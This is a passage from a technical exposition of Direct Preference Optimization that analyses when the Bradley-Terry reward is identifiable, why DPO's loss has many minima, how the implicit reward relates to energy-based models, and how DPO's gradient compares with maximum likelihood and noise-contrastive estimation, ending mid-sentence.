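*MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) gives Ford's 1957 condition for a set of comparisons to determine the Bradley-Terry scores. However one divides the items into two groups, some item in the second group must have beaten some item in the first. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other. The scores that make the data most likely then exist and are unique up to a constant added to all of them.

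The condition fails if one group wins every comparison with the other, and the gap between the groups then grows without limit. The simplest case is a response that never loses. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, point out that its score becomes infinite even if the comparisons link all the items. The condition also fails if nobody compared the two groups, because the data then contain no information about the gap between them.

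The running example fails in this way if the dataset compares only A and B. Suppose B still wins two times out of three and β is 1. The loss is then at its minimum whenever B's implicit reward exceeds A's by 0.693. Because the reference model gives A twice the probability of B, this happens whenever the policy makes them equally likely. A policy that gives A and B probability t each, and C the remaining 1 − 2t, is therefore optimal for any t strictly between 0 and 0.5.

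| t | Probability of C | Implicit reward of A | Implicit reward of B | Implicit reward of C | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.10 | −0.105 | 0.588 | −0.916 | 0.637 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.637 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | −3.912 | −3.219 | 1.366 | 0.637 |

The middle row is the best policy for the true rewards. The policy in the bottom row fits the data equally well, but it answers C 98 per cent of the time, even though no annotator has judged C. C's implicit reward can take any value below log 4 (1.386), where C's probability would reach 1.

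The KL penalty doesn't determine which of these policies DPO learns, because it belongs to the reinforcement learning objective, which averages over everything the policy writes. In DPO's loss, β and the reference model enter only through the gap between two recorded responses. The policy in this family with the smallest KL divergence from the reference model gives C a probability of about 0.26, but its loss is no lower than the others'. IPO doesn't solve this problem. Azar and colleagues give a similar example for IPO's loss, with infinitely many optimal policies, and their proof of uniqueness assumes that the data can include every response the reference model can produce.

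*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) generalises the point with a matrix, Q, which has a row for each recorded comparison and a column for each combination of prompt and response. Each row contains 1 for the preferred response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. For example, if the columns are A, B and C, and B beats A twice and loses to it once, the rows are (−1, 1, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). Multiplying Q by the list of implicit rewards gives the reward gap in each comparison, and the loss depends only on these gaps.

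Changes to the rewards that Q maps to zero form its null space, and they leave the loss unchanged. In the example they have the form (a, a, c), which adds the same amount to A and B and any amount to C. Because probabilities must add up to one, a and c determine each other, so one degree of freedom remains, the t in the table. A real dataset leaves far more, because there are vastly more possible responses than comparisons.

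Their Proposition 1 states that DPO's loss has infinitely many minima that put probability on responses outside the data if two conditions hold. Every prompt must have at least one response outside the data, and the null space must contain a non-zero change that affects only responses in the data. The proof starts from one minimum, uses such a change to lower the probability of some responses in the data, and gives the freed probability to a response outside it.

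Every dataset meets the condition on the null space, since one can always lower the rewards of all the recorded responses to a prompt by the same amount. The paper presents this condition as the harder one to meet and offers conflicting preferences as a way to meet it. Conflicting preferences matter instead because, without them, one response may win every time, and then there is no minimum for the proof to start from.

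The paper's example has three equally likely responses and two comparisons between the first two, each of which wins once. It lists (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) as policies that minimise the loss. A language model can't reach either, because it gives every response some probability. The loss is also undefined at (0, 0, 1), where it contains the ratio 0/0. Both policies are limits of (t, t, 1 − 2t), which minimises the loss for every t strictly between 0 and 0.5. This correction changes little in practice, because a model can get arbitrarily close to (0, 0, 1) without raising the loss.

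In *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion from Ford's condition. DPO should make the implicit reward equal the true reward plus a constant for each prompt, but the loss has many minima and only one of them does this. The minimum is not unique if even one response never appears in a comparison, and the number of possible responses is unlimited. They use this to argue for a different loss based on an energy function.

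They also tested a trained model for this problem by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts. These mismatched responses should have far lower rewards than ordinary rejected responses, but after DPO their implicit rewards were not much lower. This is good evidence that the implicit reward can be badly wrong for responses outside the data. It is weaker evidence that the many minima are the cause, because an undertrained model could give the same result.

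A reward model trained on comparisons of A and B can also give C any score. For both methods, C's reward depends on how the network generalises. A change that makes B more likely also alters the probabilities of responses that resemble B, so the network and its training determine which of the many minima is reached. Experiments are needed to show whether that minimum is a bad one.

Pukdee and colleagues extend the idea of connection to networks that generalise. They consider pairs of scoring functions that the network could represent and that disagree about the test responses. For each pair, they divide the disagreement about the recorded comparisons by the disagreement about the test responses. The lowest such ratio is the connectivity of the data. If it is zero, two functions can agree on every recorded comparison and still disagree about the test responses, as the policies in the table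 do about C.

Pukdee and colleagues measured connectivity for reward models trained on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested on prompts from one of them, UltraFeedback. The two safety datasets had the lowest connectivity, 0.00033 and 0.000085, and gave accuracies of 74 and 75 per cent. SHP had the highest connectivity, 0.0015, and gave 78 per cent. UltraFeedback's training data gave 82 per cent with a connectivity of 0.0009, which they attribute to larger gaps between its rewards. The pattern roughly fits the theory, but the dataset with the lowest connectivity didn't have the lowest accuracy, and four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from that of a general similarity between training and test prompts.

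### When the policy cannot represent the reward

Restricting the policy removes some of this freedom, but it can also exclude the right answer. That happened in the previous section's example with P, Q and R, where the policy had only the parameter θ and DPO made the best response, Q, less likely. The reference model in that example gives every response the same probability, so Gopalan and colleagues conclude that DPO can fail to find the best policy even when the reference model covers the responses well.

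Wills and colleagues distinguish the error that comes from a restricted policy from the error that comes from preferences no scores can fit, such as cyclic ones. A larger network reduces the first error but not the second. Either can cause a high loss after training, so the loss alone isn't enough to choose a remedy.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO as a remedy for the restricted policy. During training, it adds a free parameter δ to the implicit reward of each response in the data, to absorb the part of the true reward that the policy can't represent. If δ could take any value, these parameters could fit all the preferences by themselves, and the policy would never change. AuxDPO therefore allows only values of δ that would leave the policy unchanged if reinforcement learning used them as the reward. For small changes to the policy, this means that δ multiplied by the gradient of the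 log-probability must average to zero over the reference model's responses.

In the example, increasing θ raises the log-probability of P by as much as it lowers that of Q, and at the reference model it leaves R's unchanged. The restriction therefore forces P and Q to have the same δ. Q's reward is 1 higher than P's, so θ must account for the whole difference. With β at 10, θ is −0.05 and the probabilities are about 0.32 for P, 0.35 for Q and 0.33 for R. The average reward rises from 2 to 2.02, whereas DPO lowered it to 1.97. The result no longer depends on how often the dataset compares each pair, as long as the comparisons connect all three responses.

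A language model needs two approximations. A penalty replaces the exact restriction on δ, and the reasoning about small movements assumes a large β. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. The original model scored 25.4 per cent, the DPO model 27.1 per cent and the AuxDPO model 39.3 per cent. The gap between DPO and AuxDPO was smaller when they trained on preference pairs made from MMLU-Pro itself, with DPO scoring 46.6 per cent and AuxDPO 52.0 per cent.

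These gains are large, but they don't show how much of DPO's shortfall comes from the restricted policy. The extra numbers let the loss fall without any change in the policy, so they may also limit the gaps that unanimous verdicts would otherwise widen indefinitely. IPO, which addresses those gaps but not the restricted policy, reached 31.7 per cent in the test where DPO reached 27.1.

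## Whether the implicit reward is an energy function

The implicit reward is an energy function in an exact but narrow sense. Dividing it by β and reversing its sign gives the residual energy of the policy, with the reference model as the base distribution:

E(x, y) = −log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

To check this, multiply the reference model's probabilities by exp(−E). The reference model cancels and leaves the policy:

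π_ref(y|x) exp(−E(x, y)) = π_ref(y|x) × π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) = π_θ(y|x).

The partition function Z(x) is the sum of the left-hand side over all responses. The right-hand side sums to 1 because π_θ is a probability distribution, so Z(x) is 1 for every prompt throughout training.

The best policy in the running example meets this condition, but so does a bad policy from the previous section, which gave A and B probabilities of 0.01 each and C a probability of 0.98. Its ratios to the reference model are 0.02, 0.04 and 3.92, and their average under the reference model is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 3.92 = 1. The original rewards, by contrast, have a partition function of 2.

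*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) notes that normalising each token's probabilities is enough to normalise those of whole sequences, so DPO's loss needs no extra term to keep the partition function Z at 1. Earlier residual energies for text came from a separate network, so nothing fixed their partition functions in advance.

A partition function of 1 also limits the values that implicit rewards can take. The average of exp(implicit reward/β) over the reference model's responses must equal 1, so if one response has a positive implicit reward, some other response has a negative one. A response's implicit reward also can't exceed −β log π_ref(y|x), the value it would have if the policy gave that response a probability of 1. A separate reward model has neither restriction.

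Dai and Du describe the policy as a residual energy-based model whose base is the reference model and whose energy is minus the implicit reward. They apply this to π_θ itself, so the description doesn't depend on training having reached the best policy. But they don't divide the implicit reward by β, and their definition of a residual energy has no temperature to make up for it. This makes no difference when β = 1. Suppose instead that β is 0.1 and the policy still gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The implicit rewards are then −0.069, 0 and 0.069. Without the division, these rewards give probabilities of 0.47, 0.25 and 0.27, which are close to the reference model's. Adding a temperature of β makes the description correct.

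This form isn't specific to DPO. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, stress that the best policy under a KL penalty is an energy-based model whichever algorithm developers use to find it, since the form follows from the objective. This describes the optimum, where the energy comes from the reward that developers chose. A policy only partly trained with PPO also has a residual energy relative to its reference model, but this energy doesn't yet match the reward model's scores, even after allowing for a constant per prompt.

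### Three energies for the same response

It is easy to confuse the residual energy with two other quantities. The total energy, −log π_θ, shows how likely the model is to write a response, and it equals the residual energy minus log π_ref. The reward-only energy, −r, is the reward with its sign reversed and no base distribution. For the best policy in the running example, with β at 1, the values are:

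| Response | Residual energy | Total energy | Reward-only energy | Best policy | Distribution proportional to exp(r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.693 | 1.386 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.143 |
| B | 0 | 1.386 | −0.693 | 0.25 | 0.286 |
| C | −0.693 | 0.693 | −1.386 | 0.5 | 0.571 |

A and B have the same total energy, so the model writes them equally often, even though B has a higher reward and people prefer it two times out of three. A's higher probability under the reference model offsets B's higher reward. Anyone who measured quality by the model's probabilities would rate the two responses equally.

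The residual and reward-only energies differ by 0.693 for all three responses, so they rank the responses in the same order. But they define different distributions, because only the residual energy reweights the reference model's probabilities. Without the reference model, B would be twice as likely as A. The two distributions would be the same at β = 1 if the reference model gave every response the same probability.

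*Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (Oi, Ukai and colleagues, 2026) rewrites DPO with two energies of this kind. Its posterior energy, −r/β − log π_ref, is 0.693 for both A and B and 0 for C. These values are the total energies in the table minus log Z, which is 0.693 for the original rewards. The posterior energy therefore differs from the total energy of the best policy only by a constant for each prompt, and the two are equal if the implicit reward replaces r.

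Their likelihood energy is −r, the reward-only energy, but they use it differently from the last column of the table, normalising it over only the two responses in a training pair. This gives the Bradley-Terry model. The names fit Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, only when β = 1, because the posterior energy multiplies the reward by 1/β and the likelihood energy does not. They give the residual energy no separate name.

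An experiment in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows how much residual and total energy can differ. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on pairs of routes through a graph. The preferred route was always a Hamiltonian cycle, which visits every vertex once and returns to the start, and the rejected route never was. Such a cycle is easy to check but believed to be hard to find in general. On new graphs, the implicit reward ranked the correct route higher in 99.3 per cent of pairs, compared with 98.0 per cent for a separate reward model. Yet the trained model couldn't write a single correct cycle, even for the graphs it had trained on.

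The construction behind their theorem explains why this is possible. Multiplying the odds of a correct response by exp(δ/β) is enough to make the implicit reward of every correct response exceed that of every incorrect one by δ. With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model produces a correct cycle once in 10^20 attempts, the new model produces one about once in 5 × 10^15, and its implicit reward still ranks every pair correctly. So a correct response can have a low residual energy and a very high total energy.

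### Whether the identity is empty

The implicit reward is defined for any pair of language models, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) also notes, so every such pair has a residual energy with a partition function of 1.

If we swap the policy and the reference model in the running example, the implicit rewards become 0.693 for A, 0 for B and −0.693 for C, so A is now the best response and C the worst. The partition function is still 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, so the identity holds for both a reward and its negative.

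This objection is correct about the identity. No behaviour of a model could contradict the identity, so it can't explain why a model behaves in one way and not another. It does show that DPO's loss depends on the change in a response's probability relative to the reference model, but that is also clear from the loss itself.

Results that seem to come from the energy form usually depend on further assumptions. For example, Tan and Hong consider a model that revises one answer into another, and prove that a single number for each answer determines how much more likely a revision is than its reverse. They assume that the reward for a revision is the gain in some measure of quality, that the pretrained model goes back and forth between two answers at rates that depend only on how common each answer is, and that training has reached the optimum. If the prediction failed, one of these assumptions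 would be wrong, but the energy identity would still hold.

The energy becomes informative when it is used outside the two models that define it, for example by applying it to a different base model. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) discusses methods that take the ratio between a small model's next-token probabilities after and before training, raise it to a power and multiply a larger model's probabilities by the result. In the running example, suppose a new base model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Multiplying these by the old ratios of 0.5, 1 and 2 gives weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. The weights sum to 1.3, which is the new partition function, and dividing by it gives probabilities of 0.08, 0.31 and 0.62. The identity doesn't determine whether people will prefer the new model's responses.

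The other way is to compare the energy with what people want.

### What it takes to match human reward

The substantive claim is that the implicit reward equals the reward behind people's choices, up to a constant for each prompt. A policy for which this is true always exists if there is such a reward. As *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, the step from reward to policy and back assumes nothing about the reward, so it also works for the true one and its own best policy. Whether DPO finds that policy depends on several conditions, most of them familiar from the previous two sections:

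- People's pooled preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, so that there is a single reward to recover.
- The data show how often each response wins.
- The comparisons connect all the responses to a prompt, or the network generalises correctly to unseen responses.
- The reference model gives every response some probability, and the policy can represent the distribution that the true reward implies.
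- Training gets close to the minimum of the loss.
- Whoever computes the implicit reward uses the same reference model and β as the training did.

Changing the reference model can change the order of the implicit rewards, whereas changing β only rescales them. With a uniform reference model, the best policy in the example has implicit rewards of −0.288 for A, −0.288 for B and 0.405 for C, so A and B tie. The weights of a DPO-trained model therefore don't determine its implicit reward on their own.

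Razin and colleagues compared how well implicit rewards and explicit reward models generalise. They trained both kinds from the same six language models, which had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, using the same loss and the same preference data, UltraFeedback. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, whereas the implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of the response's tokens.

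When the team paraphrased the test responses or translated them into another language, the implicit rewards ranked them less accurately than the explicit rewards did. The implicit rewards were often less accurate on ordinary test responses too. But they did as well or better on mathematics and code, which the training data didn't focus on, so their weakness is sensitivity to wording.

Their analysis of the gradients suggests one reason is that raising the implicit reward of one response may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it, if the paraphrase uses different tokens. A paraphrase keeps the meaning, so a person's preference should change little. This is good evidence that a real model's implicit reward differs from human reward by more than a constant per prompt. An explicit reward model also makes errors, but in this comparison it made fewer on reworded text.

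### The same energy, token by token

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its implicit reward is a sum with one term per token:

β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = Σ_t β log(π_θ(y_t|x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t)).

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is everything before it. Longer responses have more terms. The partition function at each position is also 1, because both models normalise their next-token probabilities.

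A term in this sum isn't quite a score for a token, although it looks like one. Suppose that A is one token long, and that B and C are each two tokens long and share their first token. The reference model gives probability 1/2 each to A's token and the shared token. After the shared token, it gives probability 1/2 each to B's second token and C's. People judge only complete responses, so the whole reward comes at the last token.

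Rafailov and colleagues treat writing as a series of decisions, in which the state s is the text so far and the action a is the next token. For the best policy they derive

β log(π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s),

where s′ is the text after adding the token. The value V*(s) measures how much reward is still to come from s. With the reference model as the base, it is β times the log of the average of exp(future reward/β) over the reference model's continuations, an average that leans towards the good ones. After the shared token it is log(0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4) = log 3, or 1.099. At the prompt it is log 2, or 0.693, which is β log Z for the original rewards. Once a response is complete it is 0.

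| Token | Reference probability | Best policy | Reward | Value before | Value after | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's only token | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| First token of B and C | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.693 | 1.099 | 0.405 |
| B's second token | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.693 | 1.099 | 0 | −0.405 |
| C's second token | 0.5 | 0.667 | 1.386 | 1.099 | 0 | 0.288 |

The shared first token has a positive term although it receives no reward, because it makes a good response possible. B's second token has a negative term although it receives 0.693, because C was still possible and would have received more. Adding the terms for each response gives the same implicit rewards as before: −0.693 for A, 0 for B and 0.693 for C. The intermediate values cancel in each sum, leaving the total reward minus the value at the prompt.

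Rafailov and colleagues call the right-hand side of their equation the optimal advantage. In reinforcement learning, an advantage is the difference Q* − V* between the value of taking an action and the value of the state before it. But their formula for Q* includes a term β log π_ref, so Q* − V* equals β log π*, not the log-ratio. For the first token of B and C, Q* − V* is −0.288, the log of 0.75, while the log-ratio is 0.405. If the reference term is left out of Q*, the right-hand side is the optimal advantage. The versions with and without the term correspond to the total and the residual energy of a single token, respectively.

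Dai and Du give the corresponding relation for policies in general, where the energy of an optimal policy is the negative of such an advantage. They point out that this energy already takes future rewards into account, so recovering the reward for a single step requires removing their contribution.

For preferences between complete responses, this can't be done. Suppose B and C both earn 0.693 with their shared first token, and C earns another 0.693 with its second. The totals are the same as before, but the value after the shared token drops to log 1.5, or 0.405. The log-ratio of the shared token is then 0.693 + 0.405 − 0.693 = 0.405, as in the table, and the other log-ratios don't change either. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to every token's reward, for any function Φ of the text so far (taken as zero once the response is complete), changes neither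 the best policy nor the preferences. A large log-ratio for a token therefore doesn't show that people liked that token.

The implicit reward may still show where a response goes wrong. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job interview and introduced two errors, a salary offer of 250,000 instead of 38,000 and a management job instead of an entry-level one. They scored both versions with a DPO-trained Pythia 2.8B and report that the token rewards picked out the erroneous statements, while the rewards for other tokens changed little. They describe this as a qualitative result. A few examples can't establish how often token rewards locate an error, and words that contradict the post might also stand out for reasons unrelated to the preference data.

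Rafailov and colleagues draw a second consequence from the equation, that planning ahead for the highest reward, with the reference model's log-probability added, is the same as searching for the most likely response under the optimal policy. They tried this with beam search, which extends several partial responses at once and keeps the most likely ones. On 256 held-out summarisation prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15 per cent over a single beam, but larger numbers of beams made the summaries worse. Strictly, this search looks for the lowest total energy, which depends on the reference model's log-probability as well as the learned reward, though Rafailov and colleagues present it as a search over the reward.

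### Every autoregressive model has an energy

The objection that the identity is empty also applies at the level of tokens. Rafailov and colleagues show that any language model is optimal for some token-level reward. A network gives each possible next token a score, or logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The logits always fit the definition of Q* for some reward. That reward isn't unique, because adding the same number to all the logits at one position changes the reward but leaves the probabilities unchanged.

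*Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better If You Treat It as an Energy-Based One* (2022) uses this spare degree of freedom to define an energy for an ordinary language model, then trains the model with that energy. The implicit reward is a different quantity because it depends only on the two models' probabilities, which don't change when all the logits shift by the same amount.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, work out the full correspondence between models that score whole responses and models that choose one token at a time. Let r(s, a) be the part of the whole-response score, or negative energy, that belongs to token a after text s. The matching logit is

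q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′),

where V(s′) is the log of the sum of exp(q) over the tokens that could come next. For the final token there is no V term. If the score of a response doesn't divide naturally among its tokens, all of it can go to the last one. The conversion is one-to-one, and the log of the energy model's partition function equals V at the prompt.

The score has to include the reference model's log-probability to produce the best policy of a KL-penalised objective. With β at 1, the weights of A, B and C in the running example are then 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The probability of each first token depends on the total weight of the responses that start with it. This total is 0.5 for A's token and 1.5 for the token shared by B and C, which gives probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. A model that generates one token at a time must already reflect these totals in its first-token probabilities.

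Converting logits to energies takes only one pass along the response. The number of operations grows with the vocabulary size times the length, so 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 take about 10 million operations. The reverse conversion has to visit every possible continuation, and there are about 10^500 of them. Blondel and colleagues therefore describe reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as a way to distil an energy-based model into an autoregressive one without carrying out this conversion. DPO has the same target but learns from comparisons of finished responses.

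It is easy to leave out the V term. Oi and colleagues extend DPO by giving every prefix of a response an energy, and build the next-token probabilities directly from the prefix rewards. If the whole reward comes with the last token, as in the table, neither of the two possible first tokens has a reward, so their probabilities stay at 50–50. The resulting policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.167 and 0.333. It scores 0.549 on the KL-penalised objective, against 0.693 for the best policy and 0.520 for the reference model. Their construction gives the best policy if the prefix rewards already include the value of possible continuations, so the result depends on how the reward is divided among the tokens.

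Their loss also makes a different assumption about how people compare responses. DPO adds up the token terms and applies the logistic function once, whereas Oi and colleagues apply it to the difference at each position and multiply the results. The product is the probability that one response wins separately at every position. If it wins each of two positions with probability 2/3, the product is 4/9, and the product for the other response is 1/9. These don't add up to 1, so they can't be the probabilities of the two possible verdicts on the pair. Both methods use the same log-ratios, but only DPO's loss keeps the Bradley-Terry model for complete responses.

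The correspondence that Blondel and colleagues prove is exact when the model can assign any logit to any token after any text. A real network can only approximate the correct logits. If every logit is within ε of its correct value, the KL divergence between the network's distribution and the target is at most 2Tε, where T is the maximum length. An error of 0.01 per logit allows a divergence of up to 10 when the maximum length is 500 tokens. Actual errors may partly cancel, but accuracy on single tokens guarantees little about whole responses. Blondel and colleagues also prove that a transformer can make ε arbitrarily small, though the proof needs internal representations that grow with the vocabulary.

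In a test of the theory on synthetic language models small enough to compute the partition function exactly, an energy-based model and an autoregressive one were trained on the same example responses. They converged to the same loss and had similar loss curves. Both learned by maximum likelihood, which has a single best distribution for a given set of examples. DPO learns from comparisons, and when these leave out some responses, its loss has many minima, so the two kinds of model may end up with different distributions.

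Blondel and colleagues also leave open how much harder it is to learn the logits than the energy. An energy-based model can score the finished response, but an autoregressive model has to estimate the value of every possible continuation from the text so far. DPO's implicit reward depends on how accurate those estimates are.

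## The two halves of the gradient

Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit an energy-based model, acts on the energy of every response, including responses that never appear in the data. Its gradient (the vector of slopes used to update the parameters) has two parts, one for the data and one for the responses the model produces. DPO's gradient also has two parts, one for the preferred response and one for the rejected response. DPO's second part is much narrower, because it covers only the rejected response instead of everything the model could produce.

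### Maximum likelihood and its two phases

For a given prompt, the loss on an observed response y is the negative logarithm of its probability under the energy-based model:

−log p_θ(y) = E_θ(y) + log Z_θ.

Since Z_θ sums exp(−E_θ(y′)) over all responses y′, differentiating its logarithm gives each response a term −∇E_θ(y′), multiplied by its probability p_θ(y′). The gradient of the loss is therefore

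∇E_θ(y) − Σ_y′ p_θ(y′) ∇E_θ(y′).

Training moves the parameters against this gradient. The term ∇E_θ(y), called the positive phase, lowers the energy of the observed response. The sum, called the negative phase, raises the energy of every response in proportion to its probability under the model.

Suppose each response has its own free energy. If a response has 30 per cent of the probability under the model but makes up only 10 per cent of the data, the negative phase outweighs the positive phase and the response's energy rises. The phases balance only when every response has the same share in the model as in the data. The negative phase therefore also raises the energy of a response that is common in the model's output but absent from the data.

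The sum covers too many responses to compute, so it has to be estimated from samples, and sampling from an energy-based model is slow. The usual method is a Markov chain, which makes small random changes to a starting point until the result is a fair sample from the model. Geoffrey Hinton's contrastive divergence (2002) shortens the process by starting the chain at a training example and stopping after a few steps, often just one. If the model already matches the data, these steps leave the distribution unchanged and the two phases cancel on average. But such a short chain stays close to the data, so a response far from any training example can keep a low energy because the chain never reaches it. Dai and Du describe variants that start from random noise instead.

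A language model avoids the problem during ordinary fine-tuning because its next-token probabilities already add up to one, so it computes the negative phase exactly for each token.

### What cancels in DPO

Write r̂(y) for the implicit reward of y. The loss on a pair is −log σ(r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l)), and its slope with respect to the gap is −σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)). The reference model is frozen and contributes nothing to the gradient, which is

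−β σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) [∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)].

The factor σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) weights each pair's gradient. It is 0.5 when the two implicit rewards are equal, 0.95 when the rejected response's reward is higher by 3, and 0.05 when the preferred response's reward is higher by 3. DPO therefore gives most weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly or only just ranks correctly.

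The bracket raises the likelihood of y_w and lowers that of y_l, which is easy to mistake for a positive and a negative phase. But each log-likelihood gradient has both phases inside it. With the policy written as an energy-based model, they are

∇log π_θ(y_w|x) = −∇E_θ(x, y_w) + Σ_y′ π_θ(y′|x) ∇E_θ(x, y′)

∇log π_θ(y_l|x) = −∇E_θ(x, y_l) + Σ_y′ π_θ(y′|x) ∇E_θ(x, y′).

The sums are identical because both responses answer the same prompt, so they cancel, leaving ∇E_θ(x, y_l) − ∇E_θ(x, y_w). Training lowers the energy of y_w and raises that of y_l, and no term acts on any other response. Z(x) cancelled in the second section for the same reason, and this is the gradient of that result. The cancellation lets DPO avoid computing the intractable sum, but it also removes the negative phase.

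The part that lowers the energy of y_w matches the positive phase of maximum likelihood, apart from the weight and β. The negative phase of maximum likelihood averages over the policy's own responses, whereas DPO uses a single recorded response, y_l, which the policy may now almost never produce. DPO also has a different stopping condition. The gradient from a pair is zero once the win rates implied by the policy match the observed ones, which fixes the ratio of the two responses' probabilities but does not constrain the probabilities of other responses.

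The running example shows the difference in numbers. A, B and C each have one free logit, so the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits and the energies are minus the logits. Training starts at the reference model with β at 1 and takes a single step on the verdict that B is better than A. With a learning rate of 0.811, DPO raises the logit of B and lowers the logit of A by log 1.5, or 0.405. The last two columns show a maximum likelihood step on B alone at the same learning rate.

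| Response | Reference probability | Logit change, DPO | Probability after DPO | Logit change, maximum likelihood | Probability after maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.405 | 0.348 | −0.405 | 0.334 |
| B | 0.25 | +0.405 | 0.391 | +0.608 | 0.461 |
| C | 0.25 | 0 | 0.261 | −0.203 | 0.205 |

DPO leaves C's logit unchanged, but C's probability still rises from 0.25 to 0.261. The step cuts A's weight by a third, from 0.5 to 0.333, and raises B's by half, from 0.25 to 0.375. The total weight falls to 0.958, and dividing by that total raises C's probability. If the reference model had given A 0.25 and B 0.5, the same logit changes would have lowered C's probability to 0.214, and in both cases the result doesn't depend on C's quality.

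The reward plays no part in the negative phase either. Maximum likelihood lowers the probability of C only because the model produces C and the training example was something else, even though C has the highest reward of the three. If the data were a representative sample of good responses, C would appear in it and the positive phase would raise its probability. The negative phase suppresses all unseen responses, which is how it protects against the bad ones.

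The missing phase doesn't by itself move the policy towards C. If DPO continues on comparisons that B wins two times out of three, the probabilities given by these free logits settle at 0.369 for A, 0.369 for B and 0.261 for C, far from the policy that fits the same comparisons and answers C 98 per cent of the time. But responses in a real network share parameters, so a change that favours B may also raise C's logit. If C's logit rose by 3, its probability would jump to 0.88. That rise wouldn't change the DPO loss, so DPO wouldn't push C's probability back down. Under maximum likelihood, the push against C would grow with C's probability.

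The cancellation is exact for energies of whole responses, but a network that generates one token at a time has no separate logit for each response. Suppose that, in the example, B and C share their first token and A is a single token. The averages over next tokens still cancel at the first position. At the second position only B has a term, so its average does not cancel, and this lowers the probability of C's second token relative to B's. The same step now gives probabilities of 0.308 for A, 0.415 for B and 0.277 for C. C gains more than it did with separate logits because the increase in the shared first token's probability outweighs the reduction in its second token's. DPO can therefore affect unseen responses strongly, in directions that depend on what they have in common with the pair. The next section examines this effect in trained models.

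### The closer relative is noise-contrastive estimation

DPO's gradient can also be written as

−∇r̂(y_w) + [p_w ∇r̂(y_w) + p_l ∇r̂(y_l)],

where p_w = σ(r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l)) and p_l = 1 − p_w. This has the form of a maximum-likelihood gradient for a world with only two responses in it. The bracket is that world's negative phase, and the weight in the usual formula is p_l, the probability of the rejected response when the choice is between those two.

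Noise-contrastive estimation trains energy-based models in nearly this way. It turns the problem into telling data from noise, where the noise comes from a fixed distribution p_n that is easy to sample. In the ranking version, as Dai and Du present it, one data point is hidden among K noise samples and the model has to pick it out. The probability of picking sample y is proportional to p_θ(y) / p_n(y), and the partition function cancels. Now let K be 1, let the reference model supply the noise and let the policy be p_θ. The loss becomes

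−log σ(log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))),

which is DPO's loss with β at 1. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, derive the same match for any β by treating the implicit reward as the negative energy.

Contrastive divergence is a looser analogy. Its negative samples come from the current model, so they change during training, whereas DPO's rejected responses are fixed when the dataset is made, like the noise in noise-contrastive estimation. DPO still resembles contrastive divergence in that a rejected response is often similar to the preferred one, much as a one-step Markov chain ends near its starting point.

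DPO matches noise-contrastive estimation in form but doesn't inherit its guarantees. Given enough data, ranking noise-contrastive estimation recovers the right energy if the noise can produce everything the data can, and if the noise samples are independent draws from a distribution whose probabilities are known. In DPO, the rejected responses serve as the noise, but they are in the dataset because someone liked them less than an alternative, and there is often only one per prompt. If the dataset compares only responses A and B, a third response C never appears as noise, so the first condition fails. Dai and Du add that more noise samples bring noise-contrastive estimation closer to maximum likelihood, and that the model learns little from noise that is too easy to tell from the data.

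### Adding responses to other prompts

Hong and colleagues published one such attempt, Energy Preference Alignment (EPA), at ICML in 2025. They start from an ideal model in which the probability that people would rate y the best of all possible responses to x is proportional to exp(r(x, y)). For the running example, this is the reward-only distribution from the previous section. They replace r with the implicit reward and fit the model by maximum likelihood. The fit has a single optimum, where the implicit reward equals the true reward plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

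The theorem is correct, but it requires data that a preference dataset doesn't contain: how often each response, including C, is the best of all. EPA instead has to assume that a response written for another prompt is a bad answer to this one.

For a prompt x, the EPA loss is

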